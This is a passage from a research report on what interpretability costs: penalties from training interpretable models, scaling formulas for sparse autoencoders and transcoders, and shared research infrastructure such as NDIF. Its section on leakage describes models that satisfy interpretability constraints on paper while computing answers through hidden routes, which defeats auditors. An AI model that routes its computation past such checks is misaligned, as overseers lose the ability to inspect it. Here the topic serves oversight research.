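The scores also don't describe what happens in the 32 layers before the module. For the prompt about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the module could show which concepts favoured "Austin", but not whether the model had first identified Texas. Madsen and colleagues say they don't claim the whole model is understandable. In this respect the module is closer to a large set of built-in probes than to an attribution graph, though the model's output passes through the module.

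### Who pays

Research teams usually train sparse autoencoders on their own budgets. They can train one instead of 400, wait until a question comes up, or abandon the method without customers noticing. A training penalty meant to make the model interpretable affects the product itself. The developer has to accept it before anyone knows which behaviour will need explaining, and every reply then either takes more compute or comes from a weaker model.

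A developer that accepts the penalty also reaches a given level of ability later than a rival with the same budget. The table shows the delay if leading developers' training compute grows fourfold each year, along with the extra compute for a model the size of LLaMA-65B.

| Penalty in training compute | Extra H100-hours | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3,000 | 3 days |
| 10% | 30,000 | 25 days |
| Twice the compute | 300,000 | 6 months |
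| 100 times | 30 million | 3.3 years |
| 1,000 times | 300 million | 5 years |

Anthropic cut the overhead of its safety classifiers from about 23% to roughly 1%, which gives a rough idea of how much overhead a frontier developer will tolerate. Those classifiers block dangerous answers directly, whereas the benefit of an interpretable model is less certain. A company in close competition might therefore accept a few per cent of extra compute for an interpretable model, but seems much less likely to accept a doubling.

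OpenAI is a frontier developer, but it trained its weight-sparse models for research. Guide Labs offers Steerling-8B to users through a product called Clarity. Guide Labs has more reason to accept a capability penalty because explanations set its model apart, while a company that sells the most capable model would give up part of its main advantage. A rule that applied to every developer would remove the competitive disadvantage, but not the penalty itself.

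### Where computation can hide

The main objection to building structure into a model is that the trained model may formally satisfy the constraint while computing its answers some other way. Research on concept bottlenecks calls this leakage. In an example from *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025), a classifier that should label someone as male stores the name of a basketball team in its concept "young". Accuracy doesn't suffer, so the leak is hard to notice. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) measures leakage as accuracy beyond what the true concepts allow. If the true concepts allow at most 80% accuracy and the model scores 85%, the extra five points come from other information. Attempts to make these models more accurate can make leakage worse, according to *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025).

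Information can also bypass the concepts. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) treats any such bypass as a direct route for leakage, and Steerling-8B has one. Because ε is defined as whatever k and u leave out, the three parts always add up to the original activation. The module therefore doesn't restrict the model's predictions in normal use, and the concepts account for most of them only because of pressure during training.

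Madsen and colleagues tried removing ε, the term that lets predictions bypass the concepts, from a model with 1.5 billion parameters. The loss stayed well above the usual level, and accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, levelled off at about 31% instead of 36%. They kept ε, so the encouraging scaling result is for a model whose predictions can bypass its concepts, and a strict version would perform worse.

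They can reasonably reply that users can see how much of each output comes from ε, and therefore when the concepts explain little. And if a concept called "sports" also carries information about gender, its name is incomplete, but its calculated effect on the word scores is still correct. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* adds that leakage falls when designers restrict which concepts can influence one another and the answer.

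How a designer enforces the structure also affects how reliable it is. *The Standard Interpretable Model* (2026) found that constraints in the loss held only approximately, and only on inputs like the training data, while constraints in the architecture held on all inputs. Steerling-8B's architecture enforces the split into three parts, but the match between concepts and their names depends on the loss. The names are therefore likely to be least reliable on unusual inputs, which are often the ones an auditor cares about.

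This objection applies less to weight-sparse models, because a zeroed connection can't carry anything and all the others can be inspected. But one number in these models can still hold several meanings. In the bracket circuit, for example, the strength of a single activation encodes how deeply a list is nested. On harder tasks, Gao and colleagues found that concepts were spread over several components that also did other work. They accept that more capable models may solve problems in ways that have no simple description. A developer could then accept the full penalty of training a sparse model and still be unable to interpret the complete circuit.

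## Does the cost of analysis grow faster than the model?

One argument for building interpretable models from the start, made by Sharkey and colleagues in January 2025, is that ordinary models may become too expensive to take apart as they grow. They left open whether "relative scaling costs are sub- or supra-linear" for sparse dictionaries, and so whether analysis takes a shrinking or a growing share of a developer's compute.

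To measure this directly, someone would have to train equally good dictionaries for every layer of several models of different sizes. Later studies have measured parts of the problem, such as how many tokens a dictionary needs. Much of the rest can be calculated using the usual rules for counting FLOPs.

### One dictionary per layer

Suppose a model has L layers and each activation has d numbers. By the standard formula, the model has about N = 12Ld² parameters. An analyst trains one SAE per layer, with k latents for every number in an activation, or kd latents in total. The encoder and the decoder have kd² parameters each, so the dictionaries for all the layers have

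2kLd² = kN/6

parameters. Training them on T tokens takes six FLOPs per parameter per token, which comes to kNT. Running those tokens through the model to collect the activations takes another 2NT. If the developer trained the model on D tokens, using 6ND, the analysis-to-training ratio is

(kNT + 2NT) / 6ND = (k/6 + 1/3) × T/D.

The model's size cancels out of the ratio of dictionary-training compute to model-training compute. LLaMA-65B's activations have 8,192 numbers, so a dictionary of 262,144 latents per layer has k = 32 latents for each number. If the dictionaries are trained on 8 billion tokens and the model on 1.4 trillion, training the dictionaries takes 3.2% as much compute as training the model, or about 9,800 H100-hours.

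The formula is approximate. For dictionaries of 131,072 latents at every layer of Gemma 2 9B, again trained on 8 billion tokens, it gives 0.64%, while counting the actual parameters gives 0.46%. The estimate is too high because Gemma 2 has more parameters than the standard formula gives for its depth and width.

The ratio can grow with scale only if k or T/D grows. T/D may well shrink, because developers train larger models on more text. Google trained Gemma 2 2B on 2 trillion tokens and Gemma 2 9B on 8 trillion. If k and T stayed the same, the compute used for dictionaries, as a share of the model's training compute, would be a quarter as large for the 9B model as for the 2B model.

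### How many latents and tokens are enough

Gao and colleagues trained dictionaries of different sizes on GPT-4 until they stopped improving. The number of training tokens needed grew as about the 0.65 power of the number of latents, or the 0.6 power for GPT-2 small. For a given model, compute is proportional to latents times tokens, so for GPT-4 it grows as about the 1.65 power of the number of latents, and ten times as many latents take about 45 times as much compute.

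They expected this rule to break down eventually. If a fixed number of latents is active on each token, a dictionary ten times as large gives each latent fewer than half as many examples to learn from. At a large enough size, each latent would have almost no examples.

Adding latents also reduces the error slowly. Gao and colleagues fitted a formula to the reconstruction error for GPT-4. With 32 latents active per token, the part of the error that a larger dictionary can remove is proportional to the number of latents raised to the power −0.16. Halving that part takes about 71 times as many latents and, if the rule for tokens still holds, over 1,000 times as much compute. The formula puts the error for 16 million latents at about 0.30, on a scale where always guessing the average activation scores 1, and about 0.20 of that would remain however large the dictionary became.

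Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data*, separated two quantities that T combines, the total number of activations an SAE trains on and the number of distinct ones. They worked mainly with one layer of Llama-3.1 8B. In each experiment they kept the total fixed but stored only some of the activations and trained on them repeatedly. With 1.28 billion activations in total, a dictionary of about 16,000 latents needed roughly 20 million distinct activations to come close to its best quality, and one with about 128,000 latents needed 160 million. The number of distinct activations needed therefore grew roughly in proportion to the size of the dictionary. Repeating activations couldn't make up for having too few distinct ones, since an SAE can't learn a concept that is missing from the stored activations.

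Reusing activations saves compute as well as storage. For the smaller dictionary, total compute would fall from about 12 H100-hours to under one, and for the larger one from about 16 to 6. These are estimates, because Koriagin and colleagues didn't measure running times. An analyst who trains dictionaries for every layer would save much less compute, because collecting the activations is only about 6% of the total when k is 32.

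These results make it possible to say how fast dictionaries can grow before analysis outpaces training. Suppose a developer makes a model ten times as large, keeps its proportions and trains it on ten times as many tokens. Training compute rises by a factor of 100, while depth and width each rise by about 2.15. If the analyst uses g times as many latents per layer and follows Gao and colleagues' rule for tokens, the compute for the dictionaries rises by

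2.15 × 2.15 × g^1.65.

This stays below 100 if g is below about 6.4. If the tokens must grow in proportion to the latents, as Koriagin and colleagues' results for different activations suggest, g must be below about 4.6. Keeping k constant requires a g of only 2.15. Dictionary compute then rises about 16-fold under the first rule, and its share of training compute falls to a sixth of its earlier value.

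Gao and colleagues found that larger models need more latents to reach the same error, and that adding latents reduces error more slowly in larger models. Similarly, Koriagin and colleagues found that a dictionary of about 32,000 latents explained 80% of the variance in the activations of Qwen3-1.7B but 74% for Qwen3-8B. Neither result shows whether the necessary increase in latents is above or below the limit, so Sharkey and colleagues' question remains open for dictionaries of equal quality.

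### The price of finding everything

The answer is clearer when the goal is to find every concept in the model, which Templeton and colleagues expected to take more compute than training the model. At just one layer of LLaMA-65B, an SAE would need a billion latents, and therefore 16 trillion parameters, to capture a concept that appears once in a billion tokens. If training the SAE requires 100 occurrences of the concept, it would take 100 billion tokens and about 10^25 FLOPs, 18 times the compute used to train LLaMA-65B.

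A model has to store concepts in its parameters, which limits how many it can represent. But this limit is too high to make complete analysis practical. If every parameter could hold one concept, k could be as high as 12d, and the ratio would be about 2d × T/D. For LLaMA-65B and 8 billion tokens, complete analysis would take about 94 times the training compute.

Few people need such a dictionary. Sharkey and colleagues point out that making a dictionary ever larger and sparser eventually gives each data point its own latent, which explains nothing. An auditor checking whether a model can help with biological weapons can also train a smaller dictionary on relevant text. The compute an analysis needs therefore depends on how complete the auditor wants it to be, which the auditor can choose separately from the model's size.

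### Cross-layer transcoders for Gemma 2

A CLT has about (L + 3)/4 times as many parameters as single-layer dictionaries with the same number of latents, so its ratio also grows with depth:

(k(L + 3)/24 + 1/3) × T/D.

For LLaMA-65B, with its 80 layers and the same k and T as before, the ratio rises from 3.2% to 63%.

The estimates by Ameisen and colleagues for two sizes of Gemma 2 make it possible to compare analysis with training at two scales.

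| | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 2.6 billion | 9.2 billion | 3.5 times |
| Training tokens | 2 trillion | 8 trillion | 4 times |
| Training compute (FLOPs) | 3.1 × 10^22 | 4.4 × 10^23 | 14 times |
| CLT compute (FLOPs) | 3.8 × 10^20 | 6.9 × 10^21 | 18 times |
| Analysis-to-training ratio | 1.2% | 1.6% | 1.3 times |

The elasticity of analysis compute is the logarithm of its growth factor divided by the logarithm of the model's growth factor. It is log 18 / log 3.5, or about 2.3, when model size is measured in parameters, but only about 1.1 when size is measured in training compute. If the 1.1 figure held, a thousandfold increase in training compute would roughly double the ratio of analysis compute to training compute, from 1.6% to about 3%.

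Both plans have about 33 latents per layer for every number in an activation, so k hardly changes. The ratio rises mainly because the larger model has 42 layers instead of 26. A drop in the share of tokens, T/D, from 0.05% to 0.0375% partly offsets this.

Two planned runs illustrate the calculation but don't establish a law. The elasticity depends heavily on the number of tokens the planners chose for the larger CLT, which was 3 billion. With 2 billion, the elasticity against training compute would be 0.94, and with 4 billion it would be 1.2. Ameisen and colleagues describe their own rules for training length as best guesses, not precise scaling laws.

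Better software could also remove the effect of depth. Ameisen and colleagues estimated that code that skips inactive latents, like Google DeepMind's for Gemma Scope 2, could reduce FLOPs by a factor of up to about half the number of layers. They thought moving data between chips would then be more likely to become the bottleneck.

### How the other methods scale

The same reasoning gives elasticities for the other methods. The values in the table apply when models keep the same ratio of depth to width as they grow and developers increase parameters and training tokens by the same factor, as DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla study recommended. Training compute then grows as the square of the parameter count, while depth and width each grow as the cube root of the parameter count.

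| Work | What the cost is proportional to | Elasticity in model size | Elasticity in training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training a probe on a fixed set of examples | Model size | 1 | 0.5 |
| Attribution patching on one prompt pair | Model size | 1 | 0.5 |
| Training an NLA for a fixed number of steps | Model size | 1 | 0.5 |
| J-lens from a fixed set of prompts | Model size × width | 1.33 | 0.67 |
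| Exact patching of every head or neuron | Model size × depth × width | 1.67 | 0.83 |
| SAEs for all layers, fixed k and T | Model size | 1 | 0.5 |
| SAEs for all layers, fixed k, T growing with D | Model size × training tokens | 2 | 1 |
| CLT, fixed k and T | Model size × depth | 1.33 | 0.67 |
| CLT, fixed k, T growing with D | Model size × depth × training tokens | 2.33 | 1.17 |

Only the last row exceeds 1 in the right-hand column. Even exact patching, which researchers often avoid because it takes so much compute, needs less compute relative to training as models grow. Running a probe on live traffic scales best because the work per token grows only with the model's width. The NLA row is the least certain, since a larger model's activations may take more training steps to describe equally well.

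These figures are more reassuring for developers than for outsiders. When a model becomes ten times as large, exact patching takes 46 times as much compute, and the J-lens takes about 22 times as much. A developer that has just used 100 times as much compute for training may not notice the increase, but a university's budget doesn't grow because a company trained a larger model. The elasticity in model size matters more for the university, and every such elasticity in the table is at least 1. A method can therefore take a shrinking share of the budget at the companies that build the largest models while taking a growing share for everyone else.

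### A measured example

In *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Chen, Luo and Pan (2026) report running times for models that differ in size by a factor of 500. Their method is designed to find the training examples that caused a particular part of a model to develop. It uses influence functions, which estimate from gradients how training data affects behaviour, but calculates them only for the parameters of one component, such as an attention head.

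| Model | A100-hours for tracing |
|---|---|
| Pythia-14M | 11.6 |
| Pythia-31M | 14 |
| Pythia-70M | 16.8 |
| Pythia-160M | 47.3 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 80 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 384 |

Chen and colleagues describe the growth as sublinear in one place and approximately linear in another. The elasticity in model size is about 0.56 over the whole range and about 0.8 between the two largest models. The second figure is probably a better guide to larger models, because very small models don't fully use a GPU. The comparison is imperfect because the team analysed about 1 million training samples for the smallest model but 820,000 for Pythia-160M, and because OLMo-2 is from a different model family.

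One research team looked for the origins of induction heads, which help a model continue a repeated pattern. If the text contains "A B" and later another "A", the head makes the model more likely to predict "B". To check their results, the team retrained four Pythia models with the most influential training samples removed or duplicated, changing no more than 10% of the data. Removing the samples delayed or weakened the heads, and duplicating them made the heads develop sooner. Changing the same number of random samples had almost no effect. Many of the influential samples were repetitive material such as LaTeX and XML code.

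Retraining was practical only up to 160 million parameters. For the OLMo models, the team could compute the estimates but had to judge them by reading the top-ranked samples. The elasticity of 0.8 therefore applies to producing an explanation. Testing that explanation by retraining has an elasticity of 1 in training compute, because it requires repeating the whole training run, or at least the stage in which the head develops. This difference is serious for anyone choosing methods by reliability, since researchers may continue to use the estimate on models too large for them to verify it.

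### Whether larger models are harder to understand

Researchers' work might grow as well as compute if large models spread each task over more components, since there would be more to find and read. Venkatesh (2026) tested this in *Architecture, Not Scale* on two families of open models. Pythia uses standard attention, in which each head has its own keys and values, the numbers that determine which tokens the head draws information from and what it copies. Qwen2.5 uses grouped-query attention, in which several heads share one set of keys and values to save memory. Most leading models now use grouped-query attention or something similar.

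Venkatesh switched off attention heads in order of importance until performance on a task had fallen by 80%, and counted how many this took. A low count means the model relies on a few heads for that task. The study used three tasks: indirect object identification, continuing repeated random sequences, and recalling facts that every model in the family knew.

| Model | Indirect object | Repeated sequences | Shared facts |
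|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 5 | over 20 | 135 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2 | 22 | 50 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 3 | 28 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 | 6 | 1 |

The counts differ far more between the two families than between sizes within each family, and they don't rise steadily with size. Pythia-160M can't really do the repeated-sequence task, so its first entry in that column means little. The counts also depended heavily on the choice of facts. When Venkatesh tested each Pythia model on all the facts it could recall, the count fell from 135 to 36 and then to 4 as the models grew.

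The evidence that attention design causes the difference is weaker. As Venkatesh acknowledges, Pythia and Qwen2.5 also had different training data, tokenizers and training methods. A proper test would need two models that differ only in attention. The counts aren't quite comparable either. Qwen2.5-7B has 28 heads per layer but only four sets of keys and values, so removing one set affects seven heads at once, and some of the measured concentration comes from the way it is measured.

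A low count of critical heads may not mean that a model is easy to understand. In the two larger Qwen models, the critical head for object identification and factual recall was in the first layer. Removing it may damage information that the model needs for almost everything, in which case the damage doesn't explain how the model does those two tasks. Venkatesh found that removing a random head from a middle layer did no damage, but testing whether removing the first-layer head also ruins unrelated tasks would be a better check.

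Concentration mostly saves the time people spend studying the heads they find, rather than compute. An analyst still has to test every head, which takes the same number of forward passes whether 1 head turns out to be important or 135. The study is good evidence against assuming that larger models are harder to analyse, but it is not evidence that large models with grouped-query attention are easy to analyse.

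### What the formulas leave out

The ratios so far cover one analysis of one finished model. Developers train many versions of a model, and a dictionary fitted to one version may not suit the next. A CLT that takes 1.6% of training compute would take 16% if the developer rebuilt it for ten checkpoints. Fine-tuning an existing dictionary takes much less compute, but someone has to check that its latents still mean the same things. Research on how models develop needs even more versions. Chen and colleagues retrained their Pythia models partly because the public checkpoints were too far apart to show a head forming.

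A developer that changes only the last stage of training may also need new SAEs, even though the compute for the main run hasn't changed. Sharkey and colleagues cite a study in which SAEs trained on ordinary text generally lacked good latents for refusing harmful requests, while SAEs trained on chats had them.

Some methods need compute that grows faster than the length of the text, which matters because AI agents can work for hours and produce very long transcripts. For a 9-billion-parameter model, a full attribution graph of one 100,000-token transcript would take about 23,500 H100-hours. That is 100 times as much as for 10,000 tokens and roughly 10% of the compute used to train Gemma 2 9B. Tracing only the most influential latents avoids most of this computation, but an auditor then depends on software to select which parts of a long transcript matter.

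The largest omission may be the time people spend reading descriptions of latents. The SAEs for LLaMA-65B in the first example would have 21 million latents. If people checked descriptions for 5% of them at a minute each, one person would need almost nine years of full-time work. With k fixed, the number of latents grows as the two-thirds power of model size, so a model ten times as large would have nearly five times as many.

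Language models can write the descriptions, which replaces reading time with compute. Suppose each description requires a model to process 10,000 tokens of examples and checks. An 8-billion-parameter model would need about 1,900 H100-hours to describe all 21 million latents. A 70-billion-parameter model would need about 16,000, which is more than it took to train the SAEs.

Laboratories have already reduced the compute they use for this step. Gao and colleagues wanted to detect explanations that were too broad. An older scoring method, for example, could give high marks to the explanation "stop" for a latent that responds only to "don't stop" and "can't stop". Using GPT-4 to detect such errors was "extremely expensive", so they used a program that looks for simple patterns of tokens. It needs much less compute but can't express most of what an English description can. Compute limits determined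 the method more clearly here than in many decisions about which tools to train, because the team said it would have preferred to evaluate English explanations if it could find a way to do so with less compute.

### When capability outgrows training compute

Comparing analysis with training compute makes sense only if training compute is a good measure of how much there is to analyse. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, gave reasons to doubt this in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026). He wrote that algorithmic progress has contributed more than anything else to the recent growth in capabilities. Anthropic trained most of its 2026 Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier, with less than 10^26 FLOPs. If a CLT takes 1.6% of training compute, one for such a model would take less than 900,000 H100-hours, or $2.7 million at $3 an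 hour.

Epoch AI's *The Least Understood Driver of AI Progress* defines algorithmic progress as needing less training compute to reach the same capability, through better algorithms or data. Estimates of the annual reduction vary widely. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which puts different benchmarks on a common scale, estimates about sixfold. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) cites an older estimate of threefold for 2012–2023 and gives 16- to 60-fold for 2023–2025. The higher figures include training after the main run and measure how quickly developers can match a capability that someone has already reached.

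Suppose the work needed to understand a model depends on what it can do and not on how much compute was used to train it. As training becomes more efficient, the compute for analysis would stay the same while the compute for training fell. The table shows how the ratio of analysis compute to training compute would change if it started at 1.6%.

| Yearly reduction in training compute for the same capability | Ratio after one year | Time until analysis equals training |
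|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 5% | 3.8 years |
| 6 times | 10% | 2.3 years |
| 16 times | 26% | 1.5 years |
| 60 times | 96% | 1 year |

This is close to a worst case. If developers reach the same capability with a smaller model, the dictionaries shrink with it and the ratio doesn't change. If they use the same model but less text, T/D rises unless the analyst can also use fewer tokens. Interpretability methods are also becoming more efficient, through changes such as reusing activations and skipping inactive latents, so we needn't assume that analysts in 2027 will use the methods of 2025.

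Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers after its main training run, makes the comparison even harder. Kaplan's article replied to Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who had published his company's record of pretraining loss, the error in predicting text before reinforcement learning. Kaplan objected that this measure leaves out everything models gain from reinforcement learning. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of the article, lists his examples. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on an index of capability. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137, compared with 149 for o3.

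A dictionary made for the first of those Claude models might describe much of what the third one represents about language and the world. It would be less likely to have latents for what later training added, which is often what an auditor wants to examine. An analyst who judged by pretraining loss would see almost no reason to update the dictionary.

The choice of measure matters in practice because Pachocki proposed linking the two kinds of progress. Each laboratory would agree not to pass certain limits, based on loss and other measures, until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour reached a given level. A laboratory might similarly promise to spend 1% of its training compute on interpretability. If training algorithms became six times as efficient in a year, that promise would then provide only a sixth as much compute for analysing a model of the same capability. A budget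 based on capability, or on the questions auditors have to answer, would avoid this problem but be harder to calculate in advance.

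## Shared infrastructure for research on open models

University researchers with limited compute budgets can study large open models, whose parameters anyone can download, by sharing a running copy with other groups or using analysis tools that someone else has trained.

### Which models academics study

In *NNsight and NDIF*, Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024) provide the most direct evidence on academic practice. They started with the 411 works cited in a recent survey of interpretability research and removed surveys, software papers, work on closed or custom models and anything from before 2019, which left 184 papers. For each paper, they recorded the largest model studied and that model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test on which guessing gives 25%.

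Of the papers published since February 2023, 60.6% studied only models that scored below 40%, although much better open models existed. In 2019–2020, the median open model was 2.7 times as large as the median model in the papers. By 2024, it was 10.3 times as large.

All the papers come from one survey's reference list, so they may not represent the field, and the count stops in 2024. A paper from March 2023 could hardly have used a model that came out that month. Some older models had no MMLU score, so the team estimated one from models of similar size. The team was also building a service meant to close the gap.

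The count doesn't show that compute caused the gap either. Mistral 7B, an open model from September 2023, scored about 60% and takes up about 15 gigabytes, so it fits on a single research GPU. Anyone still using GPT-2 in 2024 probably had another reason, such as comparing results with earlier work. Compute better explains why so few papers studied the very largest models, since a model with 530 billion parameters needs about a terabyte of GPU memory just to run.

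Most academics have far less than that. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026) cites a 2024 survey in which a typical academic AI researcher could use about four GPUs at a time, and 85% had no budget for cloud computing. Published papers may also understate how much computing the work required. In *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (2025), 46% of first authors reported using more GPUs than their papers mentioned, and 15% reported using fewer.

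Some recent interpretability papers state that hardware determined their choice of models. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) uses the largest model in each family that would run on one A100. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026), a study of probes, covers 29 models but leaves out four with 32 to 72 billion parameters because they didn't fit in memory.

*Frontier Lag* (2026) covers AI research more broadly, examining 18,574 papers that evaluated language models and were published up to April 2026. The median paper's models were 10.45 points behind the best model of the time on Epoch AI's capability index, roughly the distance between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Among the 746 papers that gave the date of their tests, the gap was 3.52 points.

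*Modelpedia* (2026) catalogues 1,026 findings about models from two years of ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Llama, GPT and Mistral models were the most studied. These counts don't separate out interpretability research, but Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) complain in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* that much of it uses small models and simplified tasks.

### Sending the experiment to the model

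The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), which Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues built at Northeastern University, keeps large open models loaded on shared machines. Researchers write experiments with NNsight, a free Python library, and send them to a model over the internet.

One of the team's examples uses activation patching on Llama 3.1 8B. The first prompt is "The Colosseum is located in the city of", and the second is the same sentence about the Louvre. The experiment copies the activation for the last token of "Colosseum" at an early layer to the matching position in the Louvre prompt. This changes the model's answer from "Paris" to "Rome".

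On the researcher's own computer, NNsight loads the shape of each layer in the model but no parameters. When the researcher's code runs, the library records each step without carrying it out. These records form an intervention graph, which lists the activations to read, the calculations to do with them and the places to write the results back into the model. An experiment can't use an activation to change an earlier step in the same run, because the model computes that step before the activation exists.

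NNsight sends the graph of recorded steps to NDIF as text. The server runs the model, carries out those steps at the right points and returns only the values the researcher chose to save. Petals, an earlier system for sharing large models, has to send the activations to the user's computer and back for every change, which made patching much slower in the NNsight team's tests.

The graph also makes it safe for strangers to share a model. Users can't change the stored parameters, so one person's experiment doesn't affect the next person's. Anthropic's internal system, Garçon, lets researchers run any code on a model, so each user needs a separate copy.

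### What sharing saves

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues timed activation patching on a batch of 32 sentences, both on a dedicated machine and through NDIF.

| | Dedicated machine | NDIF |
|---|---|---|
| Loading Llama 3.1 8B | 6.0 seconds | 0.5 seconds |
| Patching one batch | 0.33 seconds | 1.00 seconds |
| Loading Llama 3.1 70B | 43.6 seconds | 0.7 seconds |
| Patching one batch | 1.99 seconds | 2.37 seconds |

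NDIF saves loading time because the model is already in memory, but each batch takes longer because the request has to travel over the network. The dedicated machine catches up after about 114 batches with the 70-billion-parameter model and after about eight with the smaller model. A researcher who already has a suitable machine therefore gains little speed from NDIF on a long experiment.

Researchers save more by not having to rent their own machines. At two bytes per parameter, Llama 3.1 405B takes up 810 gigabytes, more than eight H100s can hold. Renting two machines with eight H100s each costs about $420,000 a year at $3 per chip-hour. A group that runs experiments for half an hour a day would leave them idle 98% of the time. If 50 such groups shared them, each would pay about $8,400 a year.

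Sharing a server works only if the groups don't all run their experiments at once. In a test with up to 100 simultaneous users of Llama 3.1 8B, the median response time rose roughly in proportion to the number of users, because the server handled their requests one after another. The team planned to combine several users' experiments in a single forward pass to use the chips more efficiently.

### NDIF in 2026

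The US National Science Foundation (NSF) awarded Northeastern $9 million for NDIF, according to NCSA's *DeltaAI Utilized in Groundbreaking Research Project to Democratize AI*. NCSA, the University of Illinois supercomputing centre, supplies the machines, and the service is free to use. NDIF's *Get Started* lists several sizes of Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek-R1 among the available models. NDIF's *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI* adds OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B and an image generator, and says users can have other models loaded on demand.

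NDIF's *Cracking open AI's black box*, a version of its home page on an unofficial copy of the site, lists one machine with eight H200 chips and six machines with four A40s each. It labels the 8- and 70-billion-parameter Llamas "hot" and the 405-billion-parameter Llama and DeepSeek-R1 "warm", which presumably means that users have to wait for the larger two to load. The H200 machine has about 1,130 gigabytes of memory. Llama 405B needs 810 gigabytes and DeepSeek-R1 about 670, so the machine can't hold both at once.

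According to the same page, more than 110 published papers have used NDIF or NNsight. NNsight also runs on researchers' own machines, so fewer papers probably relied on the shared models. The hosted Llama models date from 2024 and DeepSeek-R1 from January 2025. Unless users ask for newer models, NDIF could therefore reproduce part of the lag that its founders measured.

Anyone can use the software, but NDIF's *The Fabric* restricts the NSF-funded machines to people with a US affiliation or a US collaborator. A German team therefore built a European version, *eDIF*, on eight GPUs with 48 gigabytes each, and tested it for six weeks in 2025. The team admitted 16 researchers from seven countries, out of 29 applicants. By the last week, the researchers were sending over 700 requests on the busiest day.

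One 70-billion-parameter model took up five of eDIF's eight GPUs, and different models couldn't share a GPU, so some memory went unused. Users rated the system about four out of five, but downloading activations was slow. Activation patching and the logit lens were among the most popular methods, and neither requires training a tool first.

### Training a tool once for everyone

NDIF splits the cost of running a model. Sparse autoencoders and transcoders also have a large one-off cost, which researchers can avoid if somebody trains the tools and publishes them. If training and publishing a tool costs F, n projects use it, and each spends q on its own analysis, then

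cost per project = F/n + q.

Training Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope suite took about 35,000 H100-hours, or $105,000 at $3 an hour. A group that needs dictionaries for only three layers of Gemma 2 9B could train them for about $465. Publishing the suite reduces total spending on compute only if it replaces at least 226 such projects.

Counting labour changes the result. If a researcher would need two weeks to get the training code working, at $100 an hour, the suite saves another $8,000 per project and pays for itself after 13 projects. If Google's engineers spent 4,000 hours on the suite, their labour raises that number to 60 projects, and Gemma Scope has very likely been used in more than that. Published tools therefore seem to save universities more in working time than in compute.

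Neuronpedia, a free website, removes most of the remaining setup. Users can look up the latents of published dictionaries or enter a prompt and get an attribution graph, all without installing anything. Training a cross-layer transcoder for Gemma 2 2B costs about $630 by the earlier estimate. Users had made more than 7,000 graphs by 2025. If all of those graphs had relied on that one transcoder, its training would have cost about nine cents per graph.

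Published transcoders have let outsiders make small discoveries. Lindsey and colleagues describe one by Michael Hanna and Aaron Mueller, who studied how Llama 3.2 1B handles sentences that begin "Because the suspect changed the file". Here "the file" may be what the suspect changed, or it may start a new clause, as in "the file was discarded". Hanna and Mueller found latents that track where clauses end, and changing these latents changed how the model continued the sentence. But Lindsey and colleagues say that the behaviour of such small models is often less exciting than what Anthropic found in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

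### Whether free tools narrow the field

Free tools could steer researchers towards the models and methods those tools cover. For example, *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) tests the labels that language models write for latents. The researchers chose Gemma 3 27B and Google's published dictionaries because they wanted to check what practitioners use. This is a good reason for an audit, but it also means that Google's decision about what to publish determined what outsiders checked. The researchers also repeated their main analyses on Llama 3.1 8B, for which another group had published dictionaries.

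*Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) points out that particular research or commercial interests determine which open models are available. The companies that release these models don't choose them to represent AI models in general. This matters if findings differ between model families, as they did in Venkatesh's comparison of Pythia and Qwen2.5, where generalizing from one family would have led to the wrong conclusion about the other.

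Researchers had already concentrated on a few models before free tools such as Gemma Scope existed. Sharkey and colleagues wrote in January 2025 that the vast majority of mechanistic work had covered only convolutional image networks, BERT-style text models and GPT-style text models. Without Gemma Scope, many of its users would probably have studied GPT-2 or another small model, so the free tools may have moved the field towards larger models while keeping it focused on only a few.

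The effect on methods is probably stronger. Researchers who have a free dictionary and no budget to train anything else will tend to ask questions they can answer with it. NDIF restricts its users less, because they can write almost any experiment on a model's activations and gradients as an intervention graph, including training a probe. But free dictionaries also helped researchers find out what was wrong with the method, as when AxBench used the ones from Gemma Scope.

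### Public computing programmes

Governments also give researchers compute directly. The US National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), which NSF leads, began as a pilot in 2024 and offers computing time, data and models from public agencies and companies. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* reports that it reached about 900 research teams and educators in two and a half years.

NSF announced a permanent operations centre for NAIRR in September 2026. *National Science Foundation Creates Operations Center for AI Research Resource* (Jamison, 2026) reports that the San Diego Supercomputer Center will run it with the Texas Advanced Computing Center. NSF's call for proposals offered up to $35 million over five years. The centre will run the website where people apply, coordinate the organisations that supply computers, and train users, so the money is mainly for making existing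 machines easier to use rather than buying new ones.

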